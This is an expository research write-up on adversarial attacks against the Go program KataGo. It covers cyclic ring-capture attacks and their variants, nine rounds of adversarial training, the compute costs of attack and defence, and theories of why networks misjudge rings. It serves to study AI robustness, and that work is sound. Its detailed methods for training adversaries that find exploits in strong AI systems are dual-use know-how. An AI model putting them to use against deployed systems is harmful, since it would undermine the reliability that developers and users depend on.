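The gift-adversary used 600 visits to KataGo's 512. To test whether it won because it searched more, Tseng and colleagues cut it to 64 visits while leaving KataGo at 512. It still won more than half its games.

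The gift attack also shows that a failed attack reveals little about a victim. The gift-adversary won no games against the undefended 2022 network, even when that network had only four visits. Yet Wu found that older networks also misjudged positions from the gift-adversary's games. It seems that the weakness already existed in the older networks, but the adversary had learned to steer only the newer network into those positions.

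### A bigger ring

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training data, and the known attacks again largely stopped working. At 4,096 visits, the continuous-adversary won 3 percent of games against the May 2024 network, compared with 65 percent against the December network. The gift-adversary's win rate, measured over 200 games at 512 visits, fell from 91 percent to zero. The continuous-adversary's win rate also fell faster than the original adversary's, which had taken several hundred million training steps to decline.

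Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network against the May 2024 network, raising the victim's visits from 16 to 1,024 during training. After 293 GPU-days, the adversary won 75 percent of games against the victim at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. Its win rate had not levelled off, but the researchers stopped because games against a victim with so many visits took a lot of compute to generate.

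The big-adversary is named for the larger, more oblong ring it makes KataGo form. In one win at 65,536 visits, the adversary leaves plenty of room for the inner group from the start, slowly surrounds KataGo's stones, and connects some of its own outer stones to give them more liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones around it, but the more liberties those stones have, the earlier it must start. Once KataGo closes the ring at move 198, it can no longer save the ring, which it loses at move 233.

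KataGo had this weakness before it trained on the February positions. The big-adversary also beat older KataGo networks of the same size. At 65,536 visits, it won 35 percent of games against the December 2023 network, while the continuous-adversary, which had trained against that network, won 27 percent. KataGo was therefore already vulnerable to a stronger attack at this level of search when the continuous-adversary was trained. Wu's additions covered the attack that the researchers had found, but the other one still worked.

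| KataGo network | Adversary | New training (GPU-days) | Adversary's win rate | With more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 2,223 | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | Original, fine-tuned | 1,155 | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 1,098 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| December 2023 | Gift | 1,697 | 91% at 512 visits | Drops sharply above 1,024 visits |
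| May 2024 | Big | 293 | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 visits |

### What each fix cost and covered

Once someone has found an attack, defending against it takes little compute. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training between the December 2023 and May 2024 networks took about 8,000 GPU-days. Games that start from attack positions made up a few tenths of a percent of self-play. If they took as much compute as other games, they accounted for a few dozen GPU-days at most, whereas the gift-adversary and the continuous-adversary together had needed almost 2,800. This leaves out Wu's time, and he could add the positions only because the researchers had already spent the compute to find the attacks.

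The protection did not extend far beyond the positions Wu added. The gift attack still worked, which is unsurprising because training on endangered rings would not teach a network about superko, however many it saw. The failures against cyclic attacks are more informative, because KataGo had trained on rings with different numbers of liberties and eyes, and on other configurations that players had sent in. It still lost rings on the side of the board, rings around an unusual pattern of cuts, and large oblong rings.

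The results suggest that a lack of variety in the positions, more than a lack of games, kept KataGo from generalising better. The share of attack games was large enough to cut the win rates of three separate adversaries to almost zero, so KataGo evidently learned from them. More games from the same positions might still have helped it generalise, but nobody has tested that on KataGo's main training run.

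### Was KataGo getting harder to beat?

There are some signs that the training made KataGo harder to beat. No later cyclic adversary matched the original's 97 percent win rate at 4,096 visits. The difference is greater when KataGo searches more. The original adversary still won 72 percent of its games at ten million visits, while the big-adversary won only 56 percent at 65,536 visits, about 150 times less search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes attacks more complicated and may narrow their range.

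The evidence that the range narrowed is weaker. It rests largely on the continuous-adversary, which always built the same inner shape. KataGo's developer advised against reading much into which variant any one adversary settles on. Cyclic positions differ in the size of the ring, the number and size of its eyes, the liberties of every group involved and much else, and once an adversary has found one combination that works, training does little to push it toward others. Tseng and colleagues similarly guessed that the continuous-adversary had progressed slowly because its training schedule was long and it had happened on a narrow type of attack that was hard to improve, rather than because the December network was harder to exploit.

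Pelrine's games support this reading. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the continuous-adversary's attack, but with the big-adversary's attack he beat it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. If the defence had left only a narrow set of difficult attacks, a person should not have found such an easy one.

Across the three defended networks, the best cyclic adversaries' win rates at 4,096 visits rose from 47 to 65 to 75 percent, while the compute used for fine-tuning fell. These trends don't show that the defence was getting weaker, because the runs had different schedules and stopped for different reasons, and each adversary built on earlier ones. With that earlier training included, the big-adversary took 3,671 GPU-days, about 65 percent more than the original adversary. But the compute used to train KataGo had almost doubled, so training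 the adversary still took about a tenth as much compute as training the victim, as it had in 2022.

Search also corrected the mistakes less well than it should have. As KataGo's visits increased, the strongest adversaries' win rates fell more slowly than those of a copy of KataGo with a fixed number of visits would have. The defended networks still met none of Tseng and colleagues' three standards. KataGo had become somewhat harder to beat, particularly with a lot of search, but an adversary needed only modest fine-tuning to beat it more often than not.

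### KataGo since May 2024

Tseng and colleagues attacked the last and strongest network of KataGo's older, smaller type. They did not attack the larger and stronger type that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024, because they would first have had to merge a newer version of KataGo into their own modified software. Searches have found no published attacks on any KataGo network newer than the one they attacked, though someone may have tried without publishing the results.

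KataGo's training has continued. In the release notes for version 1.16.5, its developers invite volunteers to contribute computing power and announce experimental support for training transformers, another type of neural network. The notes mention no tests against adversaries, though release notes for a Go program would not normally include any. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests new Go networks against a cyclic adversary, but it uses the researchers' own networks and the original adversary. KataGo's record since 2022 suggests that a good result against an old adversary is weak evidence of how a network would do against a new one.

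In August 2026, Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who once lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be very bad at the game. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-uploaded article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the human plays chaotic moves, and the program follows along and gradually loses, even with a nine-stone head start. Ke credited the discovery to people who had pitted weak programs against strong ones.

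This resembles the cyclic attack, which Pelrine had already used to beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. But the article names no current program, version or number of visits, and describes no test, so Ke's remark is a claim about Go programs in general, not evidence about KataGo's newer networks. Chaotic play alone is also not enough. Wang and colleagues tried several simple, hand-programmed strategies against the 2022 network, and none worked well once it had the rule that stopped it from passing too early.

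## Did nine rounds of attack and defence give enough variety?

David Wu could train KataGo only on known attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the search by having one program keep looking for new attacks while the victim learned to stop them. They wanted to see whether enough rounds would use up the possible attacks. After nine rounds, the victim beat every adversary it had trained against but still lost to three new ones.

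### How each round worked

The experiment began with the undefended KataGo network of 2022, labelled v0, and the original cyclic adversary, labelled a0. In each round, the researchers fine-tuned the victim against the latest adversary, froze the new victim, and then fine-tuned the adversary against it. So v1 learned to beat a0, a1 learned to beat v1, v2 learned to beat a1, and so on up to v9 and a9. No victim trained against a9, which the researchers made to test v9.

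Wu had started self-play games from selected positions, but here the victim played whole games against the adversary. The victim needs more games to learn the same thing this way, but choosing positions requires knowledge of Go and playing whole games doesn't. The victim used 300 visits per move and the adversary 600. Both used about the same amount of compute per move, because only around half of the adversary's visits query the victim's large network, and the rest query the adversary's own small one.

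Each adversary began against an easier opponent, which in the early rounds was a half-trained version of the new victim. The researchers later noticed that even the finished victim was always vulnerable when it had only one visit, so they began with the finished victim at very few visits and gradually raised the number. They stopped when the adversary won most of its games at a chosen number of visits or used up its compute budget.

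### How many games against the adversary?

The victim played 18 percent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. In KataGo's own training, games from cyclic positions made up only a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues cared more about robustness than Wu did and were willing to give up some ordinary strength for it.

They chose to take 90 percent of the data from self-play after a preliminary experiment. In it, they fine-tuned the 2022 network on ten mixtures of recorded games, with self-play supplying between 25 and 99 percent of the data. With 80 percent or less, the network often became much weaker against a frozen earlier copy of itself, and with 95 percent or more, it was slower to learn to beat the adversary.

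That figure is a share of the data, not of the games. The victim learns from both sides' moves in a self-play game, but only from its own moves in a game against the adversary, so a self-play game provides twice as much data for the policy head. With 82 self-play games for every 18 against the adversary, the self-play share is

(2 × 82) / (2 × 82 + 18) ≈ 0.90

At 4,096 visits, v9's Elo rating was 107 points below that of the 2022 network. With a gap that size, the stronger player is expected to win about 65 percent of games, and the 2022 network won 66 percent of the games the two played against each other. The loss of strength is modest, since v9's estimated rating was still more than 1,100 points above the highest that any human had reached. The games against adversaries may not explain all of it, because the researchers also switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play, such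 as handicap games, to keep their code simple.

### Every adversary against every victim

Tseng and colleagues played all the adversaries against all the victims and arranged the results in a grid, with a row for each victim and a column for each adversary. Each cell gives the adversary's win rate. The top left corner of the grid contains these pairings:

| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | a0 trained to beat v0 | Old victim, newer adversary | Old victim, newer adversary |
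| v1 | v1 trained to beat a0 | a1 trained to beat v1 | Old victim, newer adversary |
| v2 | v2's data include games against a0 | v2 trained to beat a1 | a2 trained to beat v2 |

On the diagonal from top left to bottom right, each adversary plays the victim it trained to beat, so a high adversary win rate means the attack succeeded. Below the diagonal, victims play adversaries from earlier rounds, and a low adversary win rate means the defence worked. Above the diagonal, adversaries play victims from earlier rounds.

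The researchers filled in the grid for victims with 4, 16 and 256 visits. On the diagonal, the adversaries usually won at 4 and 16 visits. Below the diagonal, victims with at least 16 visits usually beat all the earlier adversaries, not only the latest. At 256 visits, each new victim quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it was training against, but it rarely reached 100 percent, even though these adversaries play Go badly. At 4 visits, the victims never became reliable.

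### Memory, not generalisation

The results below the diagonal show that the victims were not cycling, since they kept beating the old adversaries. But they had little opportunity to forget, because KataGo trains on a sliding window of its most recent data, and here the window held 68 million positions, enough to keep the games from every earlier round. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but they think it probably helped each victim to keep beating the old adversaries. When v9 beats a3, for example, a3's games are still in v9's training data, so the win is evidence that v9 remembers old attacks but only weak evidence of how it would do against a new one.

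The adversaries, by contrast, trained for many more steps with a smaller window, so all the data from one round dropped out during the next. Yet an adversary that could beat one victim could generally beat all the earlier victims too. The simplest explanation is that each new attack exploited a weakness present since v0, and that each round of defence removed only one. The same pattern appeared in KataGo's main training run, where the big-adversary also beat networks older than the one it had trained against.

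Testing generalisation requires an adversary from outside the nine rounds, such as the continuous-adversary, which had learned to beat KataGo's December 2023 network. The victims did steadily better against it from v0 to v4, and it won only 5 percent of its games against v9. The improvement stopped after v4, perhaps because there was little left to gain. The victims probably learned something that applied beyond the attacks they had trained on. An adversary specialised to one victim can fail against another for reasons unrelated to the defence, as the gift-adversary did against the 2022 network, but that would not explain the steady improvement over four rounds.

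### The last adversary in the line

After 1,005 more GPU-days of training, a9 won 59 percent of its games against v9 at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim with more than 512 visits. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' project website, describes one of the wins at 65,536 visits. At move 39, the adversary completes a small diamond of four stones in the centre. By move 80, v9 has closed a ring around the diamond. The adversary lets the ring grow and gradually surrounds it, finishing at move 193. By then v9 can no longer save the ring, which the adversary captures at move 231.

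The adversary a9 also beat three earlier victims, v5, v6 and v8, even at 4,096 visits. These victims had seemed robust because their own adversaries, a5, a6 and a8, had done poorly against them at 16 visits or more. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three victims were probably no more robust than v9 and that their adversaries had got stuck during training. If the experiment had ended after the eighth round, researchers could easily have mistaken a weak attacker for a strong defence.

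The attack also worked on a victim that had been defended differently. Without further training, a9 won 66 percent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36 percent at 4,096. That network had trained on positions that Wu had selected rather than on games against a series of adversaries, so both defences had left at least part of the same weakness in place.

### Two adversaries that never saw the earlier victims

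The adversary a9 came from a line of adversaries trained against each successive version of the victim. An outside attacker would normally have access only to the finished program. To imitate such an attacker, Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against v9 without using v1 to v8.

They started the atari-adversary from the same early, non-cyclic version of the original adversary as the gift-adversary. It still ended up with a cyclic attack, but an unusual one that relies on bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones that face each other across a gap one line wide. If the opponent plays on one of the two empty points in the gap, the owner can connect the pairs by playing on the other. Players normally regard this as a strong shape.

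The atari-adversary gets v9 to build a long ring held together by several bamboo joints. It then surrounds the ring, leaving many of its own stones in atari. When it threatens to split a joint, v9 connects, but each connection fills one of the ring's liberties. In a sample game at 512 visits, the first joint appears at move 24 and the ring is recognisable by move 102. The adversary then encloses the ring and begins to threaten the joints at move 217. v9 connects at moves 218 and 220 but makes the fatal mistake at move 222, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. Capturing one of the adversary's stones in atari would have saved the ring.

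The stall-adversary started from the finished original adversary and trained for only 211 more GPU-days. It passes on its first few turns, and in one sample game it places no stone until move 9. When the adversary plays Black, White could respond to an early pass by passing too, and would win on an almost empty board because it receives extra points, called komi, for moving second. A default KataGo setting stops it from doing so. Turning the setting off defeats the attack when the adversary plays Black, but Tseng and colleagues expect that training with the setting off would have led to some other cyclic attack.

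It is unclear what the passes achieve. They may produce positions unlike those in the victim's training data, or they may suit the adversary's play elsewhere on the board, where it builds long groups along the second line. The attack itself is fairly conventional, and the group inside the ring closely resembles the original adversary's. This resemblance makes the attack's success more surprising, because v9 had trained on games against the original adversary since the first round.

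When v9 used 512 visits, the atari-adversary won 81 percent of its games against it and the stall-adversary won 91 percent. Neither adversary needed to search more than v9 to win. The stall-adversary did just as well with 64 visits as with 600, and the atari-adversary won 13 percent of its games with no search. But when v9 used 4,096 visits, their win rates fell to 4 and 5 percent.

The defence made some difference, but how much depends on how much the victim searches. After about 500 GPU-days, the atari-adversary was winning more than 60 percent of games against v9 at 256 visits. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to exploit the undefended network, so by this measure the nine rounds had not made v9 harder to attack at low visits. At high visits, the atari-adversary levelled off, whereas the original adversary had improved rapidly once it found its attack. At those visit counts,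 v9 would have been a much harder target for an outside attacker than the undefended network.

However, a plateau in one training run does not establish that v9 is safe at 4,096 visits. The original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before abruptly finding a strategy that worked, and Tseng and colleagues could not predict whether the atari-adversary would have done the same with more training. The results of a9 show that a working attack on v9 existed.

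### Nine attackers from one family

All nine adversaries used a cyclic attack, although they varied the size, position and contents of the ring, so the training set was less varied than nine rounds might imply. Each adversary started with its predecessor's weights and trained only until it beat the new victim or ran out of compute. If a small change to the existing attack was enough to win, training did not push the adversary towards exploiting a different kind of mistake.

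None of the nine attackers found the gift attack, although v0 may well have had that weakness from the start, as other older KataGo networks did. The atari-adversary is further evidence that the nine missed some attacks. It came from a single run with a different starting point and built a ring from bamboo joints, which Tseng and colleagues do not describe in any of the nine. Outside Go, *GPT-Red* (2026) similarly reports that attackers trained against language models often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies.

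Some rounds were also less useful for training because their adversaries were weak. The last column of this table gives the highest number of visits each victim had while its adversary was being trained.

| Round | Training the victim (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | Victim's highest visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
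| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The victims trained with 300 visits, but the adversaries in rounds five to eight trained against victims using at most 64. Such an adversary may seldom beat a victim using 300 visits, which leaves the victim few mistakes to correct. While v9 trained against a8, its win rate at 300 visits stayed at around 97 percent. Its win rate improved only with very little search, rising from 49 to 74 percent at 8 visits. Tseng and colleagues doubted whether training against weak adversaries gave the victims a useful signal.

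The victims trained against a0 to a8, so v9 had faced nine adversaries. All of them descended from the original one, and at least three were weak. Nine attacks found independently would have given more evidence about what other attacks exist. If several separate searches kept finding the same few attacks, that would be some reason to think few others remained. But when each search starts from the result of the last, it will probably find similar attacks however many others exist.

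### What would more attacks cost?

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took about 18 times as much compute as training the victims. That ratio uses an estimate of the compute a1 would have needed with better settings. Training a1 actually took 703 GPU-days, which raises the ratio to about 20 to 1. However, the researchers suspect that 420 of the GPU-days used to train a4 were unnecessary.

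An average round took 568 GPU-days for the attack and 31 for the defence, or about 600 in total. At that rate, ten more rounds would take about 6,000 GPU-days. A hundred would take about 60,000, nearly three times the roughly 21,700 GPU-days used to train the 2022 network they were meant to protect.

The estimate depends heavily on the kind of attack. This table adds 31 GPU-days of defence to the cost of each attack.

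| Cost of each new attack | GPU-days per attack | Ten attacks with defence | A hundred attacks with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the stall-adversary | 211 | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| Same as an average round | 568 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Same as a9 | 1,005 | 10,400 | 104,000 |
| Same as the atari-adversary | 1,237 | 12,700 | 127,000 |
| Same as the original, from random weights | 2,223 | 22,500 | 225,000 |

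The attacks that need the least compute start from an existing adversary, so they are likely to resemble it. Starting from an earlier point in training leaves more room for something new but takes more compute. Starting from random weights each time would take about ten times as much compute as a hundred attacks like the stall-adversary's.

These sums assume that the hundredth attack takes no more compute to find than the first. It could take more, since a better-defended victim should be harder to beat. The nine rounds can't settle this, because the researchers stopped them at very different numbers of visits. The sums also assume that each run finds an attack the victim can't already stop, and that adding defences doesn't gradually weaken the victim's ordinary play.

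With more rounds, the victim might also forget how to beat the earliest adversaries. The nine rounds of defence lasted 256 million training steps, and KataGo's training adds about 250,000 new positions per million steps. That comes to roughly 64 million positions, which almost fills the window of 68 million. If further rounds were the same length, games against the earliest adversaries would soon start to drop out. A larger window would keep those games, but each attack would then make up a smaller share of the data, and the victim might need longer training to learn from it.

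### Would a large enough collection of attacks work?

Tseng and colleagues suggested that training a Go program on a large enough corpus of attacks may defend it fully, because defending against any fixed attack took so little compute. They saw the compute needed to find attacks as the bottleneck and called for algorithms that could produce a variety of adversaries with less of it.

Using few resources per attack is not enough for this to work, because the total also depends on how many attacks there are and how many each round of defence stops. If each round stopped only the attack in its training data, a developer would need to find practically every cyclic attack, and there are far too many combinations of size, shape and position for that. The plan is realistic only if training on one attack also protects against many others.

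Some results count in the experiment's favour. The early victims got better at resisting the continuous-adversary without training against it, v9 kept its defences against all the earlier adversaries, and the two adversaries that had not trained against the intermediate victims nearly always lost at 4,096 visits. If each defence had covered only one attack, none of the victims should have improved against adversaries from outside the sequence.

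The stall-adversary is harder to reconcile with the suggestion. Its ring and inner group look much like those of the first attack in the corpus, so protection should have carried over to it most easily. Yet it needed only 211 GPU-days of fine-tuning to win 91 percent of its games at 512 visits. All three new adversaries beat v9 at that level of search, which gives no sign that attacks were running out. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, says that the victims' robustness did not transfer to unseen adversaries. That is a fair description of the results at 512 visits but a little too strong given those at 4,096.

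The results also can't show how quickly robustness grows with the number of attacks, because Tseng and colleagues trained the atari- and stall-adversaries only against v9. Much of v9's resistance at 4,096 visits might have come from the first round or two, in which case another hundred rounds might add very little. Or it might have built up steadily over all nine, which would be a better reason to continue. Training new adversaries from the same starting points and with the same budget against v1, v3, v6 and v9 would help distinguish these possibilities. If each run were as long as the atari-adversary's, this would take several thousand GPU-days, about as much as the original experiment.

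Without such a measurement, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any failed defence on too small a corpus. Nine related attacks were certainly too few for v9, but Tseng and colleagues expect that a person who had learned to beat one of them could almost certainly beat them all.

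## Why does a system that beats one cyclic attack lose to another?

After nine rounds of training, v9 beat every adversary it had trained against but lost to new ones whose attacks a person would consider similar. Researchers have suggested several reasons. Go networks may judge groups by a local rule that fails when the groups form rings, and self-play may never have required a better rule. The training data may have contained too few rings, or rings too similar to each other, for the network to learn a better rule. Search may also hide mistakes that training would otherwise correct.

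An undefended program may misjudge rings because it relies on a local rule or because it saw too few rings in self-play. Neither explanation alone accounts for why a program still misjudges new rings after training on many others.

### How the nine attacks differ

Every adversary from a1 to a9 wins by capturing a ring, but they build it in different ways. Tseng and colleagues compared them by studying game records and drawing heat maps. For each adversary, they took the board position from games it had won, at the moment it captured the ring. They rotated and reflected the boards so that the ring's centre always fell in the same part, then counted how often each point held a stone of the ring, of the group inside it, or of either player elsewhere. The victims in these games had only 16 visits, because several of the adversaries rarely beat a victim that had more.

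| Adversary | Group inside the ring | Ring and surroundings, compared with the previous adversary |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | Small and alive; the ring itself has an eye | Outer stones less regular |
| a2 | Very large | Larger ring |
| a3 | No distinctive feature reported | Smaller, less consistent ring, nearer the centre along one axis |
| a4 | Small | Nearer the centre along the other axis |
| a5 | Small | Larger ring |
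| a6 | Small | Little change |
| a7 | Usually contains two or three kos | Checkerboard pattern of stones near the board's edges |
| a8 | Usually contains one ko | Little change |
| a9 | A diamond of four stones | Slightly smaller ring |

The adversaries also differ in who claims territory first. Most of them build the inner group early and let the victim claim the area around it. Adversaries a4 to a6 instead claim an area of their own first, with the future inner group on its edge. The victim then invades and cuts that group off, which closes a ring around it.

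The kos in a7 and a8 complicate the fight because a player may have to move elsewhere before recapturing a stone. At first, a9 also used two kos in a very consistent shape, but it switched to the diamond during training.

Despite these changes, the remedy is still to capture the inner group first. But they affect much of a network's input, including where the stones are, how far the ring extends and how many liberties each group has.

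### A liberty count that goes round in circles

In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, David Wu gave his theory of why Go networks misjudge rings. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer updates every point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore travels one point per layer, and to judge a long group the network has to pass information along it over many layers.

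Wu suspects that the network counts liberties this way. Suppose the count arriving at a stone from the east is 3, and the stone has one liberty of its own. It then passes a count of 4 to the west. If ℓ(i) is the number of liberties that stone i contributes, the count it passes to its neighbour j at layer t + 1 is

m(i→j, t + 1) = ℓ(i) + the sum of m(k→i, t) over i's other neighbours k

A stone's total is its own liberties plus the counts arriving from all its neighbours. This formula simplifies Wu's description, and nobody has recovered it from KataGo's network.

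In a group without loops, the counts stop growing once they have arrived from the far ends of the group, and the total is correct. A ring has no far end, so the counts keep going round and the total keeps growing. For example, a ring of 20 stones, the outline of a six-by-six square, might have five liberties in all. After 20 layers, the counts in both directions have gone all the way round, so each stone has received 5 from each side, for a total of at least 10. After 40 layers, the total is at least 20. KataGo's 2022 network has 40 blocks of layers, enough for this to happen. If it did, a ring about to run out of liberties would look very safe.

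A correct rule would have to track which points it has already counted, which uses more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write a procedure to explore a graph but forget to mark the points it has visited. The procedure works on branching structures but goes wrong on loops. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such loops are extremely common.

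Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than one in a thousand natural games. Even then, the wrong count often gives the right answer. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he pointed out that many rings really are alive, because eyes that would be false elsewhere can be real in a ring. Training therefore does little to teach the network the harder rule.

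The best evidence for the theory comes from edited positions. When Wu broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the network's misjudgement consistently went away. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group. He found the same large errors in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which also use convolutional networks and learn from self-play. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that the main cause was a combination of convolutional networks and scarce data. But the edits only show that rings matter, and many other faulty rules would also fail on rings and work elsewhere.

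### A Go program without convolutions

A vision transformer, a network developed for recognising images, divides the board into small patches. Each layer can combine information from any two patches, however far apart. If convolutions cause the weakness, a Go program built on a vision transformer might not have it. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether such a program would have the weakness.

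Tseng and colleagues trained such a program from scratch, using only games played by its own networks. They began with four layers and moved to eight and then sixteen as progress slowed. Training took 1,247 GPU-days, though they estimate it would have taken 563 with efficient settings. The program learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same amount of compute per move. With 32,768 visits, it still played at about the level of the best humans. A version with 65,536 visits reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals.

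The original cyclic adversary won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer at 512 visits, even though it loses to amateurs and had never trained against the transformer. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned it against the transformer for about 409 GPU-days. The new adversary won 78 percent of games even when the transformer had 65,536 visits. It builds small groups inside rings near the centre and fills most of the board with stones. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits and found this the easiest of his attacks to carry out.

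For comparison, the researchers trained a small convolutional network with the same settings. The adversary that had trained against the transformer also beat this network, so its attack does not depend on the type of network. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and neither became less vulnerable as it grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust at equal strength.

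The experiment shows that a Go program can have the weakness without a convolutional backbone. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause, though they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better. But the result does not rule out a local counting rule. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board, but it might instead learn to pass totals along a group from patch to patch. The evidence therefore weakens the part of Wu's theory about convolutions, but not his suggestion that networks learn a simple rule because rings are rare.

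### Rings on small boards

The transformer might also fail because its sixteen layers are too few to analyse a ring that covers much of a full-sized board. If so, it should do better on small boards, where rings are shorter.

Tseng and colleagues could test this because their adversaries had trained on board sizes from 7 by 7 upwards, with more than half the games on the full board. They gave each victim 512 visits. The smallest board on which the adversary a9 won with its cyclic attack was 11 by 11, while the atari-adversary needed at least 15 by 15. Some adversaries also won on 7-by-7 and 8-by-8 boards, but through ordinary play as Black, probably because White's komi was too small to offset Black's advantage there. The transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board, which suggests that a few extra layers would not help much.

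The researchers also built an 11-by-11 position by hand in which Black is winning. Over ten trials with 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 percent. When they swapped a single stone to break the ring, its estimate for White correctly fell to 1.7 percent. This matches what Wu found by editing positions for convolutional networks. The transformer could evaluate almost the same fight on the same small board, so neither distance nor the general difficulty of the position explains its mistake.

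The networks may still misjudge rings on the smallest boards, even though cyclic attacks did not win there. An adversary needs space to build an inner group, let the victim close a ring around it and then surround the ring from outside. The victim can also search a larger share of the possible games on a small board.

### A network that combines both designs

A better architecture may still reduce the weakness, even if convolutions are not its only cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* introduces ResTNet, which alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. The researchers trained two ten-block networks, one entirely convolutional and one with three transformer blocks, on the same million games between strong human players on the Tygem server.

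They then tested both networks on 24 games in which Wang and colleagues' original adversary had induced KataGo to form a ring. An extra output in each network predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. A confident wrong prediction has an error of 4, and a prediction of 0, which favours neither side, has an error of 1. Assuming the average covers the stones of the ring, as its size suggests, the convolutional network was usually wrong and often confident. The hybrid's error was much lower, but still slightly higher than that of a network that always predicted 0. The hybrid was probably right about some rings and wrong about others.

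The researchers also had each network play the original adversary 30 times from each of those 24 openings, for 720 games per network. The attack succeeded 70.4 percent of the time against the convolutional network and 23.9 percent against the hybrid. Both networks had learned from the same games, so the difference is good evidence that architecture affects how well a network handles rings.

Nobody trained a new adversary against the hybrid. The pure transformer had also done well against the original adversary before a fine-tuned one beat it. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

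### Is self-play to blame?

With convolutions ruled out, Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely remaining cause. All the strong programs known to have the weakness learned through self-play, or probably did. A program that trains this way plays only against itself, so its opponent has the same blind spot and will not exploit it.

The ResTNet experiment complicates this explanation because it suggests that a network can acquire this weakness without self-play. Its convolutional network learned from human games, yet it also badly misjudged rings. However, it was much smaller and weaker than KataGo's network, so its mistakes may have had other causes.

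Endangered rings are rare in both human games and self-play. Wu recalled that a notable case turns up in top professional play only once every few years, and usually makes the Go news when it does. The evidence therefore weakens the idea that the trouble comes specifically from playing an equal opponent, and fits the broader explanation that the wrong rule seldom leads to a loss in ordinary games, whoever plays them.

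One participant in the forum thread suggested training KataGo on toroidal Go, in which opposite edges of the board connect and rings are more common. This training would produce rings through ordinary play rather than by copying a known attack. Nobody in the thread reported trying it.

Self-play also cannot fully explain why defended victims still lose, because their training included rings. A lack of rings in earlier training may explain where the weakness came from, but not why adding them stopped some variants of the attack and not others.

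### Too few rings, or rings too much alike?

A network can fit the rings in its training data without learning a general rule. It might keep its faulty rule and add exceptions, such as one for a compact ring around a square group. A new adversary would then only need to find a ring that the exceptions do not cover.

Wu's early observations fit this account. Two months after he added examples of rings to KataGo's training, the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many cyclic positions, but some kinds of position seemed harder for it to learn. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a network gradually learning one general rule might also improve unevenly.

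Too little variety in the training games seems a more likely problem than too few games. The share of games against adversaries in v9's training was dozens of times larger than the share of games that started from cyclic positions in KataGo's. Yet a9 beat v9 more often than not at 4,096 visits, and the big-adversary did the same against KataGo. The comparison is rough, because v9 had a different network and trained against adversaries for far fewer steps than KataGo trained on cyclic positions. But if the main problem were too few examples of cyclic groups, such a large increase should have helped more.

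The heat maps give some support to the idea that the rings were too similar. In the continuous-adversary's wins, for example, the ring's stones occupied nearly the same points in game after game. A defender could learn to recognise that arrangement without learning much about rings in general.

Training on one ring does not always protect against others that look similar on a heat map. The stall-adversary's rings are mostly six-by-six squares, and its heat map closely resembles the original adversary's, yet it beat v9.

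The rings may differ in ways that affect the network's output but do not appear on a heat map. The maps show where the stones tend to be, but not how many liberties each group has or the order of moves. If the network counts liberties in the way Wu describes, adding two liberties could change its evaluation more than moving the whole ring across the board. It would then be hard for a person to tell by looking whether a set of attacks is varied enough.

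### Search can compensate for the mistake

With 512 search visits, the transformer misjudged the 11-by-11 ring, but with 2,048 it put White's winning chances at 6.5 percent, which is close to correct. The network was the same both times, but the larger search read far enough ahead to correct its error.

Such corrections can be unstable. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a game in which the undefended KataGo network played with 4,096 visits. At move 248, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91 percent, and at its next turn at less than 1 percent. The estimate was back above 99 percent by move 254, fell below 1 percent at move 266, recovered to 99 percent at move 268 and collapsed again at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the ring. The search may have found the capture at some turns and missed it at others, when the estimate reverted to the network's mistaken evaluation.

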